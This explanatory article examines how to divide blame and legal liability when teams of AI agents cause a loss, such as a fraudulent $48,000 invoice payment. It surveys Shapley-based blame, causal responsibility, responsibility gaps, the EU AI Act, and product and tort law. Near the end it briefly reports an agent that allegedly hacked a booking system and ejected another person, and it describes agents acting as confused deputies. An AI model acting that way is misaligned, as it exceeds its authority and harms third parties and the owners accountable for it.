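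In another experiment, four agents earned a reward only if enough of them chose a particular action, and none of them ever did. When at least two agents had to choose it, marginal contribution and max-efficient rationality assigned no blame to anyone. When one agent was enough, marginal contribution assigned more total blame than the loss. The blame assigned by the Shapley value always added up to exactly the loss.

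The investigator also may not know how an agent usually behaves. Triantafyllou and colleagues found that using a best guess of that behavior typically gave an agent too much blame. They propose a safeguard that gives each agent the lowest blame consistent with the evidence. It is named after the jurist William Blackstone, who thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. But total blame shrinks as the evidence gets worse, which could reward an owner for keeping poor records.

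Triantafyllou and colleagues conclude that no rule is best for every purpose. For dividing a loss, efficiency seems the hardest property to give up, because the shares must add up to the full $48,000. Performance monotonicity matters more to a developer who uses blame scores to train or select agents, because a rule without it can assign an agent more blame for performing better.

### When one act changes the next

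Agents in a sequence react to one another, which makes it hard to define a cause. In *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022) study teams in which each agent acts on its own partial information, and they use two poisoning examples to explain the problem.

In one example, an assassin has two chances to poison a glass of water and will use each one unless the water is already poisoned. The assassin poisons it at the first chance, does nothing at the second, and the victim dies. To save the victim, we would have to prevent both the first poisoning and the second one that would have replaced it. The but-for test therefore absurdly counts doing nothing at the second chance as part of the cause of death.

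In the other, a bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's water. The assassin sees this and poisons the wine. Under Halpern and Pearl's definition, the bodyguard's choice is a cause of the death, because an antidote in the wine would have saved the victim if the assassin had still poisoned the wine. But the assassin would have seen the antidote in the wine and poisoned the water instead.

Triantafyllou and colleagues address this by asking what each agent knew when it acted. An act can be part of a cause only if the agent would have had the same information in the imagined scenario. Otherwise, the act becomes a background condition. In the invoice case, if we imagine the records agent reporting that there was no order, the orchestrator would have had different information, so we can't carry its approval over unchanged and count it as part of the cause.

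They also found a loophole in the degree of responsibility. An assassin who would have tried only once scores 1, but one who would have tried again after failing scores only 1/2, because preventing the death takes two changes. An agent can therefore lower its score by being ready to repeat its mistake. Their family of measures avoids this by not counting an agent's own would-be mistakes in its favour.

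To see how much these problems matter, the researchers simulated 250 complete card games that a team of two agents failed to win. Each agent held six cards, so the two made 12 choices per game. In at least half of the games, Halpern and Pearl's definition counted two or more of these choices as causes when they should have been background conditions. Correcting the errors changed the two agents' degrees of responsibility by a combined maximum of 50% to 112% in any game, depending on the measure, though typical changes were smaller.

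Even a very simple game, a 0–0 draw with five cards each, had many explanations. The researchers found 19 minimal ways in which the agents could have won. They could list them all because they knew every player's exact strategy, which nobody knows for language-model agents.

### Getting shares from reruns

For language-model agents, an investigator has to estimate the equations by changing something and running the system again, which also alters the steps that follow. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) removed one action that a web-browsing agent had chosen and restarted the agent. By the next step, the agent chose the same action as in the original run only about a quarter of the time, and the two runs were on different parts of the website.

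Part of that difference may be chance, so an investigator needs unchanged reruns for comparison. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026), an experiment on agents playing a game of hidden roles, refined this comparison. To measure the effect of a reworded speech, it reused the saved replies from before the speech in reruns with and without the rewording, so that only later replies could vary.

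Shah (2026) points out in *Causal Agent Replay* that, in this kind of test, rerunning from an early, harmless step makes that step appear to have an effect, because every later step, including the one that mattered, also gets another chance to go differently. Shah therefore picks the latest step at which trying again still changes the outcome. In version A, that would often be the orchestrator's approval simply because it came last, so the rule is better at finding where the run could still have been saved than at dividing responsibility.

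Changing one step at a time also fails when two errors cause a failure only in combination. Each step looks fully responsible if the investigator reruns it and keeps the other error, but almost irrelevant if both steps are free to vary. Shah's estimate of the Shapley value assigned 0.44 and 0.45 to the two steps in such a pair, close to an equal split of the true total of 0.91. The test used an artificial system with a known answer and no language-model agents.

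The investigator's choice of replacement for the original act matters just as much. *Agents that Matter* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calculated Shapley values for teams of agents on a planning task in Minecraft, changing the agents in several ways. The figures below show how evenly the shares were spread, from 0 (one agent had everything) to 1 (every agent had an equal share).

| Change to the agent | Peer-to-peer | Central hub |
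|---|---|---|
| Remove it | 0.713 | 0.580 |
| Give it a different model but the same role | 0.469 | 0.929 |
| Improve its instructions | 0.657 | 0.811 |

Removing an orchestrator can stop the whole system from working, so measuring responsibility by removal gives the orchestrator a large share. Replacing its model keeps the role filled, and the shares in the hub become almost equal. Among peers the pattern reverses. A statement such as "the orchestrator had most of the responsibility" therefore means little unless it specifies whether the agent was removed or its model was replaced. Lu and colleagues measured contributions to success over many tasks, but the same caution applies to a single failure. For the invoice, the useful comparison is with a bank check done properly, since nobody is asking how the company would have managed without one.

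Lu and colleagues also had a language model predict how the team would do without a given agent, which takes less compute than rerunning the task. On individual tasks, its predictions disagreed with real reruns in 30–52% of cases, mostly because it predicted success when the team failed.

Calculating an exact Shapley value from real reruns requires a result for every combination of changed and unchanged agents, which is 8 combinations for three agents, 16 for four and 1,024 for ten. If the system pays about half the time in some combination, 100 reruns estimate its true payment rate to within roughly ten percentage points. At 100 reruns per combination, version A needs 1,600 runs and a ten-agent team more than 100,000. More runs reduce random error, but as *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) notes, averaging generally cannot remove a systematic shift, such as one caused by a supplier database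 that has changed since the payment.

*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) presents a method that needs no reruns. A language model reads the record of one run and traces each part of the final answer back to the statements it is based on, and Shapley values are calculated from that map. With three agents answering medical questions, the method needed 85.7% fewer model calls than testing every combination of agents and ranked the agents similarly (a correlation of 0.81, where 1 is identical).

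The method traces what agents wrote, so it handles an invented order better than an omitted warning. The vendor agent contributed most to the loss by leaving out the change of bank details, and a map of the statements behind the payment would not show that omission. Jiang and colleagues found cases in which an agent that contributed little content had a large effect on failure.

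## Which agent could have prevented the outcome

An investigator may divide up a loss among the agents and still not know whether any one of them could have prevented it. If one could, its conduct deserves a close look. If none could, the company may want to redesign the system, because no agent in it has the power to prevent a bad payment.

Two papers by computer scientists treat this mathematically. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, describe the systems in which every outcome has at least one agent that could have prevented it. In *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (2025), they turn to systems in which no outcome has more than one. ("Diffusion" is their word for overlapping responsibility.)

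### The power to prevent

Naumov and Tao count an agent as responsible for an outcome if, at some point on the path the decision actually took, it had a strategy that would have prevented the outcome whatever the other agents did. They base this on the philosophical principle that people are morally responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. (Harry Frankfurt, whose 1969 article they cite for the principle, was arguing against it.)

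The definition is stricter than the but-for test. Suppose that in version B the budget agent votes against payment and the other two vote to clear, so the invoice is paid by two votes to one. If either of those two had voted against, the invoice would not have been paid. But neither knew how the other agents would vote, and a vote against would have changed nothing if both of the others had voted to clear. Neither agent therefore had a guaranteed way to stop the payment.

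Being able to prevent an outcome is also different from being at fault for it. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, describe a crash in which Naumov's uncle braked at a yellow light in front of a heavy lorry. The lorry would have hit him whether or not its driver braked, but the uncle could have avoided the collision by driving on. He is therefore the only person responsible in the sense of having been able to prevent the crash, although he was trying to obey the law.

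To find out whether an agent had a guaranteed way to prevent a harm, an investigator can draw the possible decisions as a tree and work backwards:

1. Mark every ending in which the harm does not happen.
2. Go back one decision. Mark that point if the agent has a choice there that leads only to marked points, whatever the others do.
3. Repeat until you reach the start.

The agent is responsible for the harm if the actual path passed through a marked point.

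### The dean and the committee

In one of Naumov and Tao's examples, a dean faces an unpopular decision. She can say yes, say no, or hand the decision to a committee of three staff members, who vote on paper ballots and decide by majority. No committee member can be sure of changing the result. The dean is responsible for either result because she could have made the decision herself at the start.

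Naumov and Tao call an agent a dictator at a given point if it can guarantee Yes from there and can also guarantee No. A system is an "elected dictatorship" if every possible path passes through a point where some agent has this power. Different paths can have different dictators, and a dictator need not be elected.

Their first theorem assumes two possible outcomes and perfect information, so every agent knows what the others have done so far. It allows agents to act simultaneously. Under these conditions, a system has no responsibility gap exactly when it is an elected dictatorship.

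If an agent on the path could have guaranteed either outcome, it could have guaranteed the opposite of what happened.

The proof of the other direction starts at the first point on any path where some agent can guarantee an outcome. Suppose that agent can guarantee Yes but not No. No other agent can guarantee No at that point, because the two guarantees would contradict each other. If the agent then plays for Yes, the process can end in Yes without any agent ever having been able to force No, so nobody is responsible for that result. In a system without gaps, the first agent that can guarantee one outcome must therefore also be able to guarantee the other.

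The second theorem covers decisions that agents make in turn, again with perfect information but with any number of outcomes. If no outcome has more than one responsible agent, the system is an elected dictatorship. With only two agents, this means one of them can decide the outcome from the start.

A variation on the dean's case shows why. Suppose she can refuse a request or pass it to one professor, who can approve or refuse it. If the professor approves it, both are responsible, because each could have refused. Avoiding this overlap requires that the dean be unable to narrow the possible results. She may choose which professor decides, but every professor she might choose must be free to give any answer.

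### Who could have stopped the $48,000

The table applies the definition to several ways of running the invoice check. The three workers or voters act at the same time, except for the peer with the final say, which acts last.

| Arrangement | Responsible if the invoice is paid | Responsible if it is not paid |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator may pay or refuse, whatever the reports | The orchestrator | The orchestrator |
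| Orchestrator may refuse, but needs two clear reports to pay | The orchestrator | The orchestrator if two reports were clear, otherwise nobody |
| Orchestrator must follow the two-report rule | Nobody | Nobody |
| Vote, with two votes needed to pay | Nobody | Nobody |
| Vote, with three votes needed to pay | All three agents | Nobody |
| One peer has the final say | That peer | That peer |

In version A, the orchestrator does not have to follow the two-report rule, so it alone is responsible. No worker could have stopped the payment, because the orchestrator could have made it regardless of what that worker reported.

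If the company binds the orchestrator to the rule, the gap returns. The orchestrator still receives the reports and sends the money, and its decision log might look the same, but it no longer has a choice. An investigator therefore needs to see its permissions as well as its log.

Version B has a gap because a payment needs only two votes and no agent controls two. Requiring all three votes gives every agent a veto, so all three are responsible for any payment. The gap remains for the opposite mistake, failing to pay a genuine supplier, because no agent alone can ensure that the payment goes through.

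These results leave out the company, which chose the rule. If we add it to the tree as the first to act, it is in the dean's position. It could have kept the decision for itself, so it is responsible whichever arrangement it chose.

### Taking turns

Designers can sometimes close a responsibility gap by having agents act one after another, so that later agents know what earlier ones did. In another of Jiang and Naumov's examples, Ann, Bob and Charles enter a dance competition that requires a woman and a man in matching colours. They choose their costumes separately, all pick different colours, and are disqualified. None of them could have guaranteed a match, so none of them is responsible. If Ann had chosen last, she could have matched one of the men, so she alone would have been responsible. If she had chosen first, both men could have matched her, and both would have been responsible.

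But taking turns doesn't always work. In many US states, a prisoner on death row receives clemency only if a board and the governor both support it. If the board refuses, the governor cannot overrule it. The board could not have guaranteed clemency either, because the governor might have refused. If the prisoner later turns out to be innocent, nobody is responsible for the execution under this definition.

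The same thing happens if the agents in version B vote in turn. Suppose the records agent votes first and the vendor agent second, and both vote to clear. The budget agent can no longer change the result. The vendor agent could not have guaranteed a refusal, because the budget agent might have cast the second vote to clear.

When no one is accountable for an outcome, Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, suggest looking for an agent that could have prevented this responsibility gap. If a conference reviewer fails to review an assigned paper, the reviewer is responsible. If nobody assigned the paper to a reviewer, there is a gap, and the committee's chair has second-order responsibility, meaning responsibility for the gap. If the chair is ill and has no replacement, there is a second-order gap.

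When the agents vote in turn, both the records agent and the vendor agent have second-order responsibility. If either had voted against, the invoice would have gone unpaid or some agent would have had a clear chance to stop it. These are also the two agents that made mistakes, but this match depends on the voting order. If the budget agent had voted first and the records agent last, the budget agent and the vendor agent would have had second-order responsibility instead.

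Jiang and Naumov prove that if *n* agents each act once, in turn, and the harm was avoidable at the outset, some agent is responsible at some order up to *n*. The result doesn't extend to simultaneous votes. In the original version B, no agent could have closed the gap alone, so nobody is responsible at the second order or any higher order.

The main alternative is to hold a group responsible, usually the smallest one whose members could together have prevented the harm. In version B, any two of the three agents form such a group, so the method gives no reason to choose one pair over another.

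Checking a small system for gaps is easy, but the work grows quickly. Thirty yes-or-no votes have more than a billion combinations. Jiang and Naumov prove that when a logical formula describes the rules of a system whose agents take turns, deciding whether the system is free of gaps is Π₃-complete, and deciding whether it is free of overlaps is Π₂-complete. Both problems are at least as hard as NP-complete problems, for which nobody has an efficient general method.

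### What the theorems leave open

An elected dictatorship has at least one responsible agent for every outcome, but it may have several. Naumov and Tao illustrate this with a simplified version of the US Constitution. Congress passes a bill, the President vetoes it, and Congress fails to override the veto. The President could have signed the bill and Congress could have overridden the veto, so both are responsible for its failure. Congress can settle the matter either way from the start, which makes the system an elected dictatorship. (The paper's introduction denies this, but its formal definitions and a later remark confirm it.)

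Similarly, a company that adds a reviewer with a veto to version A will have two parties responsible for every payment. The second chance to stop a fraud could be worth it, even if overlapping responsibility lets each party blame the other, as Naumov and Tao worry.

The condition does not require an orchestrator either. In version B, software could compare the account on each invoice with the one on file. If the two differ, the vendor agent would make the final decision, and otherwise the records agent would. The agents would still be peers, but every invoice would have one agent that can settle it. Similarly, a triage agent might only be able to pass a customer's complaint to a billing agent, which then decides on the refund.

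A system with three possible outcomes can avoid gaps without a dictator. Suppose the choices are to pay an invoice, refuse it or hold it for a person to check. The records agent strikes out one option, and the vendor agent picks from the other two. Either agent could have prevented whatever happens, but neither can force every result. Many companies let agents hold a payment, so the first theorem will often not apply to them.

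It also requires a responsible agent for good outcomes as well as bad ones. A company worried only about fraud needs a responsible agent only when fraud occurs. Jiang and Naumov require one only when an obligation is violated, and they find many systems that meet this weaker requirement without a dictator. An orchestrator that can refuse payments but cannot force them is enough to ensure that some agent is responsible for any fraudulent payment.

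### What the agent knew

Agents rarely have perfect information. In an example from Naumov and Tao, Alice holds a long straw and a short one, hiding which is which, and Bob draws one. He could have drawn the other, so the basic definition makes him responsible for the result. That seems unfair because he couldn't tell the straws apart. For such cases, Naumov and Tao also require that the agent knew how to prevent the outcome.

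Gap-free systems and elected dictatorships then no longer match exactly. A system has no gap if every path has an agent that knows how to guarantee each of the two outcomes, but some systems are gap-free without having such an agent on every path. Every path in a gap-free system must still have an agent that knows how to guarantee one outcome and has a way, perhaps without knowing it, to guarantee the other.

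Even this can leave a responsibility gap. Suppose Alice and Bob are drawing straws for a council seat, and Bob may concede instead of drawing. He knows he can lose by conceding, and one of the straws would make him win, but he doesn't know which. If he draws and wins, he is responsible because he could have conceded, but if he draws and loses, nobody is responsible.

The orchestrator in version A knew how to prevent the payment, since it could refuse the invoice, so it is responsible for the payment even under the stricter definition. But an orchestrator that refused every invoice would be useless. The company wants it to pay genuine invoices and refuse fraudulent ones, and three all-clear reports look the same in both cases. If we define the outcome as handling the invoice wrongly, the orchestrator is in much the same position as Bob with the straws. Its ability to prevent the payment is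 therefore a weak basis for blame.

This would change if the orchestrator had access to the supplier's records. It would then know a strategy for preventing the outcome, because it could compare the accounts and refuse to pay into a new one. Asking the vendor agent would not count, because a strategy has to work whatever the other agents do, and the vendor agent might give another false answer. The definition seems too lenient here, because an orchestrator should still ask an obvious question.

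### A weaker test and the cost of one decider

Version B has a gap only if responsibility requires a guarantee. *Voids or Fragmentation* (Braham and van Hees, 2018) requires only that a person contributed to the outcome and had a reasonable alternative that was less likely to contribute. All three voters contributed to the payment, and each could have avoided contributing by voting against it. If voting against it was a reasonable alternative, all three agents are responsible under this test, while none are under Naumov and Tao's. A claim that a system has a "responsibility gap" is therefore unclear unless the reader knows which definition is in use.

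It is debatable whether the budget agent could reasonably have voted against its own correct finding. The philosopher Philip Pettit does not count such votes as reasonable and concludes that committees can make decisions for which no member is responsible. Braham and van Hees reply that voting strategically can be acceptable, in which case this responsibility gap disappears. Pettit's view seems to suit agents that do checks better, since a company needs them to report what they find.

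Some responsibility gaps remain even under the weaker test. For example, two friends agree to meet but forget to say where. There are two equally likely places, and each friend goes to a different one. Neither had a better option, so neither is responsible for the missed meeting.

Braham and van Hees also consider whether everyone responsible for an outcome is responsible for the same features of it. Suppose a hiring committee splits equally between Ben, Alice and Charlie, and the chair breaks the tie in favour of Ben. Ben and Alice both work on social choice theory, and Charlie is an econometrician. The member who voted for Alice shares responsibility for hiring a social choice theorist, but not for hiring a man. The reverse is true of the member who voted for Charlie. Braham and van Hees call this fragmentation. They prove that with at least three possible outcomes, only a dictatorship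 can rule out both gaps and fragmentation.

They would rather accept some fragmentation than have a dictator. Concentrating power loses the knowledge that other participants bring, and it leaves everyone else with less chance to take responsibility. The second cost hardly applies to software agents, but the first can be large. Suppose three agents each judge whole invoices, and each wrongly clears one fraudulent invoice in ten, independently of the others. A single decider would pay 10% of fraudulent invoices, while a two-out-of-three vote would pay 2.8%. The vote has a gap in Naumov and Tao's sense, but it loses much less money. (The benefit would be smaller if the agents ran on the same model and shared its weaknesses.)

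### The Accountability Horizon

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, make a much bolder claim. They argue that once AI agents working with people become autonomous enough, no acceptable way of dividing responsibility among individuals exists. An acceptable division has to meet four conditions:

- **Attributability.** Only those who had a causal effect on the outcome bear any responsibility.
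- **Foreseeability.** Nobody's share exceeds the probability of the outcome given what they knew and did.
- **Non-vacuity.** At least one share is above some minimum.
- **Completeness.** The shares add up to 1.

The theorem applies to feedback loops with at least one person and one AI agent. In one of their examples, a doctor reviews an AI system's recommendations and sends back updates that affect its next diagnosis. Tibebu and Shemtaga give each AI agent in such a loop two scores from 0 to 1, one for how often it acts outside what its human supervisor would approve and one for how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. They multiply the two scores and call the lowest product Λ. If the smallest loop has *c* members, the conditions conflict when:

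Λ > 1 − 1/c

The argument is that there are some outcomes that no member of the loop can foresee with a probability above 1 − Λ, and that only members of the loop affect those outcomes. In a loop of c members, their shares of responsibility then add up to at most c(1 − Λ). With three members and Λ = 0.7, each share is at most 0.3 and the total is at most 0.9, so at least a tenth of the responsibility is left over.

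The proof also assumes that each AI agent's behaviour is a mixture of what a human would want and its own policy, that any agent with a causal effect on the outcome has some ability to foresee it, and that the loop settles into a single stable state. Conversations between language-model agents may not settle into one.

The foreseeability condition can prevent the shares from adding up to 1 even when no AI is involved. Suppose a driver knowingly takes a 10% risk of a crash, and the crash happens. The condition limits the driver's share to 10%, and no one else is involved to take the rest. This case has no feedback loop, yet Tibebu and Shemtaga claim that systems without such loops can always meet the conditions, as can systems below the threshold. Their proof for systems below the threshold assumes that everyone's probabilities add up to at least 1, which is false in the driver's case.

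The limit on foresight is also doubtful, because it assumes that someone who knows little about an agent's reasoning can't predict the result. But someone who knows only that a biased coin lands heads 95% of the time can predict heads with 95% confidence. Similarly, a supervisor might know nothing about an agent's private reasoning and still be almost certain that it will ignore an instruction.

Tibebu and Shemtaga first work through three systems, none of which crosses the threshold. A hospital system has a Λ of 0.175 and a trading system has a Λ of 0.621, both below their thresholds of about 0.667. A system for government offices has no loop. The trading system crosses its threshold only after they raise its agents' autonomy. They also tested 3,000 randomly generated systems, but acknowledge that this checks only whether the model is consistent, not whether it fits real deployments.

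The theorem applies only to loops that include a human, so it covers neither version of the invoice case. Adding a clerk whose objections influence the orchestrator's next proposal would create a loop of two, which has the lowest threshold, 0.5. It would be strange if adding a person who gives feedback made accountability harder. Tibebu and Shemtaga suggest avoiding small loops by preventing agents from adapting to a reviewer's responses during the same decision, but this would also stop the orchestrator from acting on the clerk's objection.

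They conclude that more transparency or auditing cannot solve the problem at a fixed level of autonomy. However, they define autonomy partly by how independent an agent's beliefs are of its supervisor's, so a tool that helps the supervisor understand those beliefs lowers the agent's autonomy. They accept that this could bring a system back below the threshold.

Even if these objections hold, limiting each party's share to what it could foresee may leave part of the loss uncovered, and somebody still has to bear that part. Tibebu and Shemtaga suggest making groups responsible, and point out that courts can already hold several defendants liable together for a harm that can't be divided among them.

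## From the agent at fault to the person or company that answers

If a court or an insurer assigns a share of the $48,000 to the vendor agent, liability for that share has to pass to a person or a company. AI agents cannot pay damages or appear in court, and courts probably won't treat them as legal persons, according to *Agentic AI Part II*, a guide from the US law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. Solicitors Journal's *Who is liable when agentic AI causes loss* lists the programmer, the model's developer, the user and the organisation that deployed the agent as candidates, and finds no court case that directly addresses the question.

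### Whose agent was it?

A company can identify the agent at fault and still not know who authorised it to act. Reid and colleagues describe three ways this can happen. The examples in the table are hypothetical.

| What breaks the link | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Several principals share the account the agent uses, or the account belongs to nobody | Agents from three departments all log in to the supplier database as "finance-service" | Give each agent its own account and permissions in the company's normal access system |
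| One agent serves several principals, and nobody records which one it is working for | The vendor agent checks bank details for both purchasing and payroll | Record the principal with every task |
| The identity system lists the agent but not its owner | The employee who set up the vendor agent has left, and its entry gives no other name | Register a named owner who oversees the agent's settings and behaviour |

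Reid and colleagues recommend using their remedies together, rather than a separate remedy for each break. They think all three breaks are avoidable because mature standards already provide the technology needed.

They also advise against letting an agent use its principal's login. If the vendor agent had used a clerk's account, the supplier database would show that the clerk had looked up the bank details.

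Even a complete register of owners doesn't always show who authorised a particular action. An agent that lacks permission for an action can send a request to one that has it, and language models tend to accept the requests they receive. Security engineers call the second agent a "confused deputy". If the records agent had no power to release money but got a payment agent to do it, an investigator following the log would identify the payment agent's owner. Reid and colleagues recommend checking authority again at every sensitive action, and giving each agent in a chain only the permissions its own task needs.

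### One company, several companies or an open network

A company that runs all the agents can make these repairs itself. When several companies connect their agents under an agreement, such as the rules of a marketplace, each has its own logs and list of owners. Reid and colleagues want such agreements to provide identities that every member can verify and a shared log in which each member signs the record of its own agents' actions.

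The agreement can also settle who pays for a loss and how to resolve disputes. This matters because a company can't reverse a deal with another company by itself. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a buyer authorises its purchasing agent to spend up to $20,000 on servers, then realises it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit. The agent had checked its limit only once, when the negotiation began days earlier, so it closes a deal above the new limit. The mistake was entirely on the buyer's side, but the buyer's only practical remedy is the marketplace's dispute process. A cooling-off period would have given the buyer time to cancel.

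On an open network, an investigator may never find the agent's owner. No organisation has the standing to issue identities to every agent. Commercial platforms can issue them to their own agents, but people who host their own agents have no comparable issuer. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could establish only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents.

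Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an Australian case in which a user asked an agent to get a place in a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed somebody else from the class. That person would probably need the booking company's records to find out whose agent did it.

### Structure and ownership are separate

Either kind of system can have one owner or several.

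| | One company owns all the agents | Different companies own the agents |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator and workers | That company answers to outsiders | The orchestrator's owner is the obvious company to ask first, but the workers' owners may also be liable |
| Peers | That company answers to outsiders | Nobody is the obvious company to ask first, unless an agreement names one |

When one company owns all the agents, outsiders can use Bovens's corporate model and leave the company to work out which agent failed.

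The agents under an orchestrator can also belong to different companies. The orchestrator's owner isn't automatically liable for everything another company's agent does just because the orchestrator can assign it work. A claimant who assumes that one orchestrator means one responsible company may sue the wrong company, or only one of several that are responsible.

### What the EU AI Act requires companies to record

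The EU AI Act's *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The Act also requires companies that provide these systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months. FireTail's *Article 12 and the Logging Mandate* (2026), a guide from a security vendor, gives the same minimum for companies that use the systems, under Article 26(6).

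None of these duties applies yet. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in sensitive areas such as education and justice, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The first duties had been due in August 2026, but the technical standards and national authorities were behind schedule. Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

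Many agents will never have to meet these requirements. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) explain in *Regulating AI Agents* that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. For example, a system that checks a company's invoices is almost certainly not high-risk.

Article 12 also doesn't mention individual agents or handoffs. It requires traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system, which a regulator could interpret as requiring a log from every agent. A company could equally argue that the orchestrator's decision log is enough, even though that log in version A omitted the vendor agent's lookup.

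The provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies an AI system, model or tool for it must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The Omnibus added fines for breaking this rule. Such an agreement could help an orchestrator's provider obtain a worker's logs, but it is hard to arrange when the orchestrator chooses its workers during a run.

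Regulators enforce the AI Act, which gives injured people no right to compensation. Claimants have to rely on other laws, and the Act can help them only by making it more likely that records exist.

### What a claimant must prove in Europe

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into their own laws. It treats software as a product, except for free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. People, but not companies, can claim compensation for death, injury, and damage to property or data. They can't claim for property used only for work, or for data used for work.

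Suppose a family buys a home-management product in 2027. Its orchestrator directs a heating agent from a second company and a weather agent from a third. The heating stays off on a freezing night, a pipe bursts, and water ruins the floor. The family doesn't know which agent failed.

In principle, the family has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. Several rules make this easier:

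1. If the family presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as logs. It can also require a form that is easy to understand, if the cost is proportionate.
2. If the manufacturer doesn't disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also does so if the family shows that an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage.
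3. Once the family has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect.
4. If technical complexity still makes the proof excessively difficult, the family only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely.

The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

The manufacturer of the whole product is liable for a defective component if it authorised or consented to the component's connection. The component's maker is liable too, unless the defect came from the design of the whole product or from the manufacturer's instructions. When both are liable, the family can recover the full amount from either company, so it doesn't have to choose between the agents. The company that pays can then seek a contribution from the other. No contract can limit what the companies owe the family.

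The outcome is less clear if the orchestrator picked the heating agent during the run, because the directive doesn't mention this case. A court might decide that a manufacturer consents to such connections by selling an orchestrator that can make them.

If the family had bought the agents separately and let them coordinate as peers, there might be no company that counts as the manufacturer of the whole system. The family would then need evidence against at least one of the agents' makers. When judging whether an agent was defective, the court would have to consider the foreseeable effects of connecting it to other products, so a maker could not defend its agent as if it operated alone.

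The directive also covers cases where the family cannot identify a liable company in the EU. They can ask the distributor to name one, and a distributor that can't do so within a month becomes liable itself. The same rule applies to some online marketplaces.

The AI Act requires companies to keep logs for at least six months, but the other European law gives the family three years to sue from the time they know, or should know, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. A company could therefore lawfully delete the decisive log long before the family sues. The duty to disclose covers only evidence the company has, so the family might then have to rely on the fourth rule.

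### What a claimant must prove in the United States

Axios notes that federal legislation on AI is moving slowly, so suing under existing law is one of the main routes to compensation in the near term. Judges seem willing to work with that law. A July 2026 study of 559 federal court opinions involving AI found that courts had mostly relied on existing law, according to Insurance Business' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*

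Under US law, much depends on whether an agent counts as a product or a service. Gabison and Xian (2025) explain in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* that a person harmed by a defective product can usually claim against any company in the supply chain, however careful that company was. With a service, the claimant normally has to show that somebody failed to take reasonable care. Software has features of both, and Gabison and Xian think agents become more like services as they become more autonomous.

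If courts treat agents as services, a company could be liable for choosing an agent carelessly or failing to supervise it. It might also be liable for the agent's conduct even if it wasn't careless itself, as employers are for their employees. This second kind of liability generally doesn't extend to independent contractors, so a company may answer for its own agents but not for an outside firm's. When an orchestrator chooses other agents, Gabison and Xian expect claims to focus on negligent supervision of the orchestrator.

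States also differ on how to divide damages among multiple defendants. Suppose the flood happened in the US and cost $60,000, and a jury assigns 70% of the fault to the heating agent's maker and 30% to the orchestrator's. Under joint and several liability, the family can collect the full $60,000 from either company. Under several liability, each company owes only its own share, so the family gets $18,000 if the heating agent's maker is bankrupt.

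A claimant who can't tell which company was at fault has a harder time. A court can order the companies to hand over relevant records once a lawsuit has begun, but the records may not exist. In *Summers v. Tice*, a 1948 California case, two hunters carelessly fired towards a third, and nobody could tell whose shot had hit him. The court made each shooter liable unless he could prove the shot was not his. This rule depends on every defendant having been careless, so it would not help the family much if only one agent had malfunctioned.

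In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) is optimistic that existing tort law can handle such problems. He compares them to medical malpractice, where courts often have to decide whether better treatment would have helped. The comparison works well when the claimant knows which agent made a mistake but not whether the mistake caused the harm. It is less useful when the claimant doesn't know whose agent made the mistake, since a patient usually knows who the doctor was.

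Anita Srinivasan, a law student who wrote about multi-agent liability in June, worries more about that second problem. She points out that California's AB 316, in force since January, stops a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. But when three companies' agents interact, the law does not settle how to divide liability among the companies. She argues that without a record of each handoff, a claimant faces a nearly impossible task and a court has no basis for dividing fault.

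This is only partly true where joint and several liability applies. The family would still have to show that each company they sued had contributed to the flood, but they could recover the full amount without knowing each company's exact share. Handoff records would then matter most to the companies, which would have to divide the cost among themselves.

### Naming the answerable party in advance

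A company can avoid some of this uncertainty by deciding in advance who will answer for any harm. Reid and colleagues suggest assigning accountability to a role, to the owner of the system, or to whoever approves its actions or maintains its safeguards. This works even when the harm came from many reasonable actions and no agent made a decisive error. A claimant knows whom to approach, and the named party has a reason to keep good records from the start.

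The usual legal argument for this approach is that the party that can prevent accidents most cheaply should pay for them. Gabison and Xian explain that this party is often the agent's provider, because users may be unable to spot or fix defects. Providers object that they can't estimate the risk because they can't predict how customers will use their agents. Contracts could divide the risk, but Gabison and Xian think that legislators and courts must first clarify who is liable by default.

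The most serious objection is that the named owner may have had no real control. An employee named in a register could become a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a system someone else designed. A fair assignment would give that person access to every agent's logs and the authority to stop a run, withdraw permissions and change the agents' settings. Reid and colleagues want human reviewers to have similar powers, including reversing an agent's actions where possible.

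The objection is weaker when the named party is a company. A company that deploys agents has chosen to take the risk, can buy insurance, and can refuse to connect to agents whose owners won't share their logs. Making it pay for an error it could not have seen doesn't imply it deserves blame.

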